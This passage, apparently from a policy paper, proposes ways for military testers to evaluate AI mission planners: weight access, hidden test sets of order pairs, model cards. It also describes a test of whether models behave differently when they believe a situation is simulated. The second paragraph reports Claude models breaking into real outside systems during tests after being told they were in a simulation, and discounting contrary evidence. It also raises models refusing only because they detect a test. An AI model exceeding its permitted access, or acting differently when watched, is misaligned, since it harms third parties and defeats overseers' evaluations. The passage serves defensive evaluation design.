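Military testers could do much of this with powers like those in DoD Manual 5000.101. They could use its provisions on access to developers' models to obtain the original weights, and its rule on hidden test data would keep the order pairs from the contractor. They could record the results in the model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limits that the Department of Defense already requires in test plans. The department would first have to extend the manual to generative AI or write the same terms into its contracts.

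The tests would mostly have to run in simulators, and a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation, and that discounted evidence to the contrary. A planner that treats an ambulance as simulated might likewise agree to an attack it would otherwise refuse, while a model that detects a safety test might refuse only because of the test. To measure this effect, testers could run some of the order pairs on a real vehicle with an inert payload, describe the mission as real in half of the runs and as an exercise in the other half, and compare the refusal rates.
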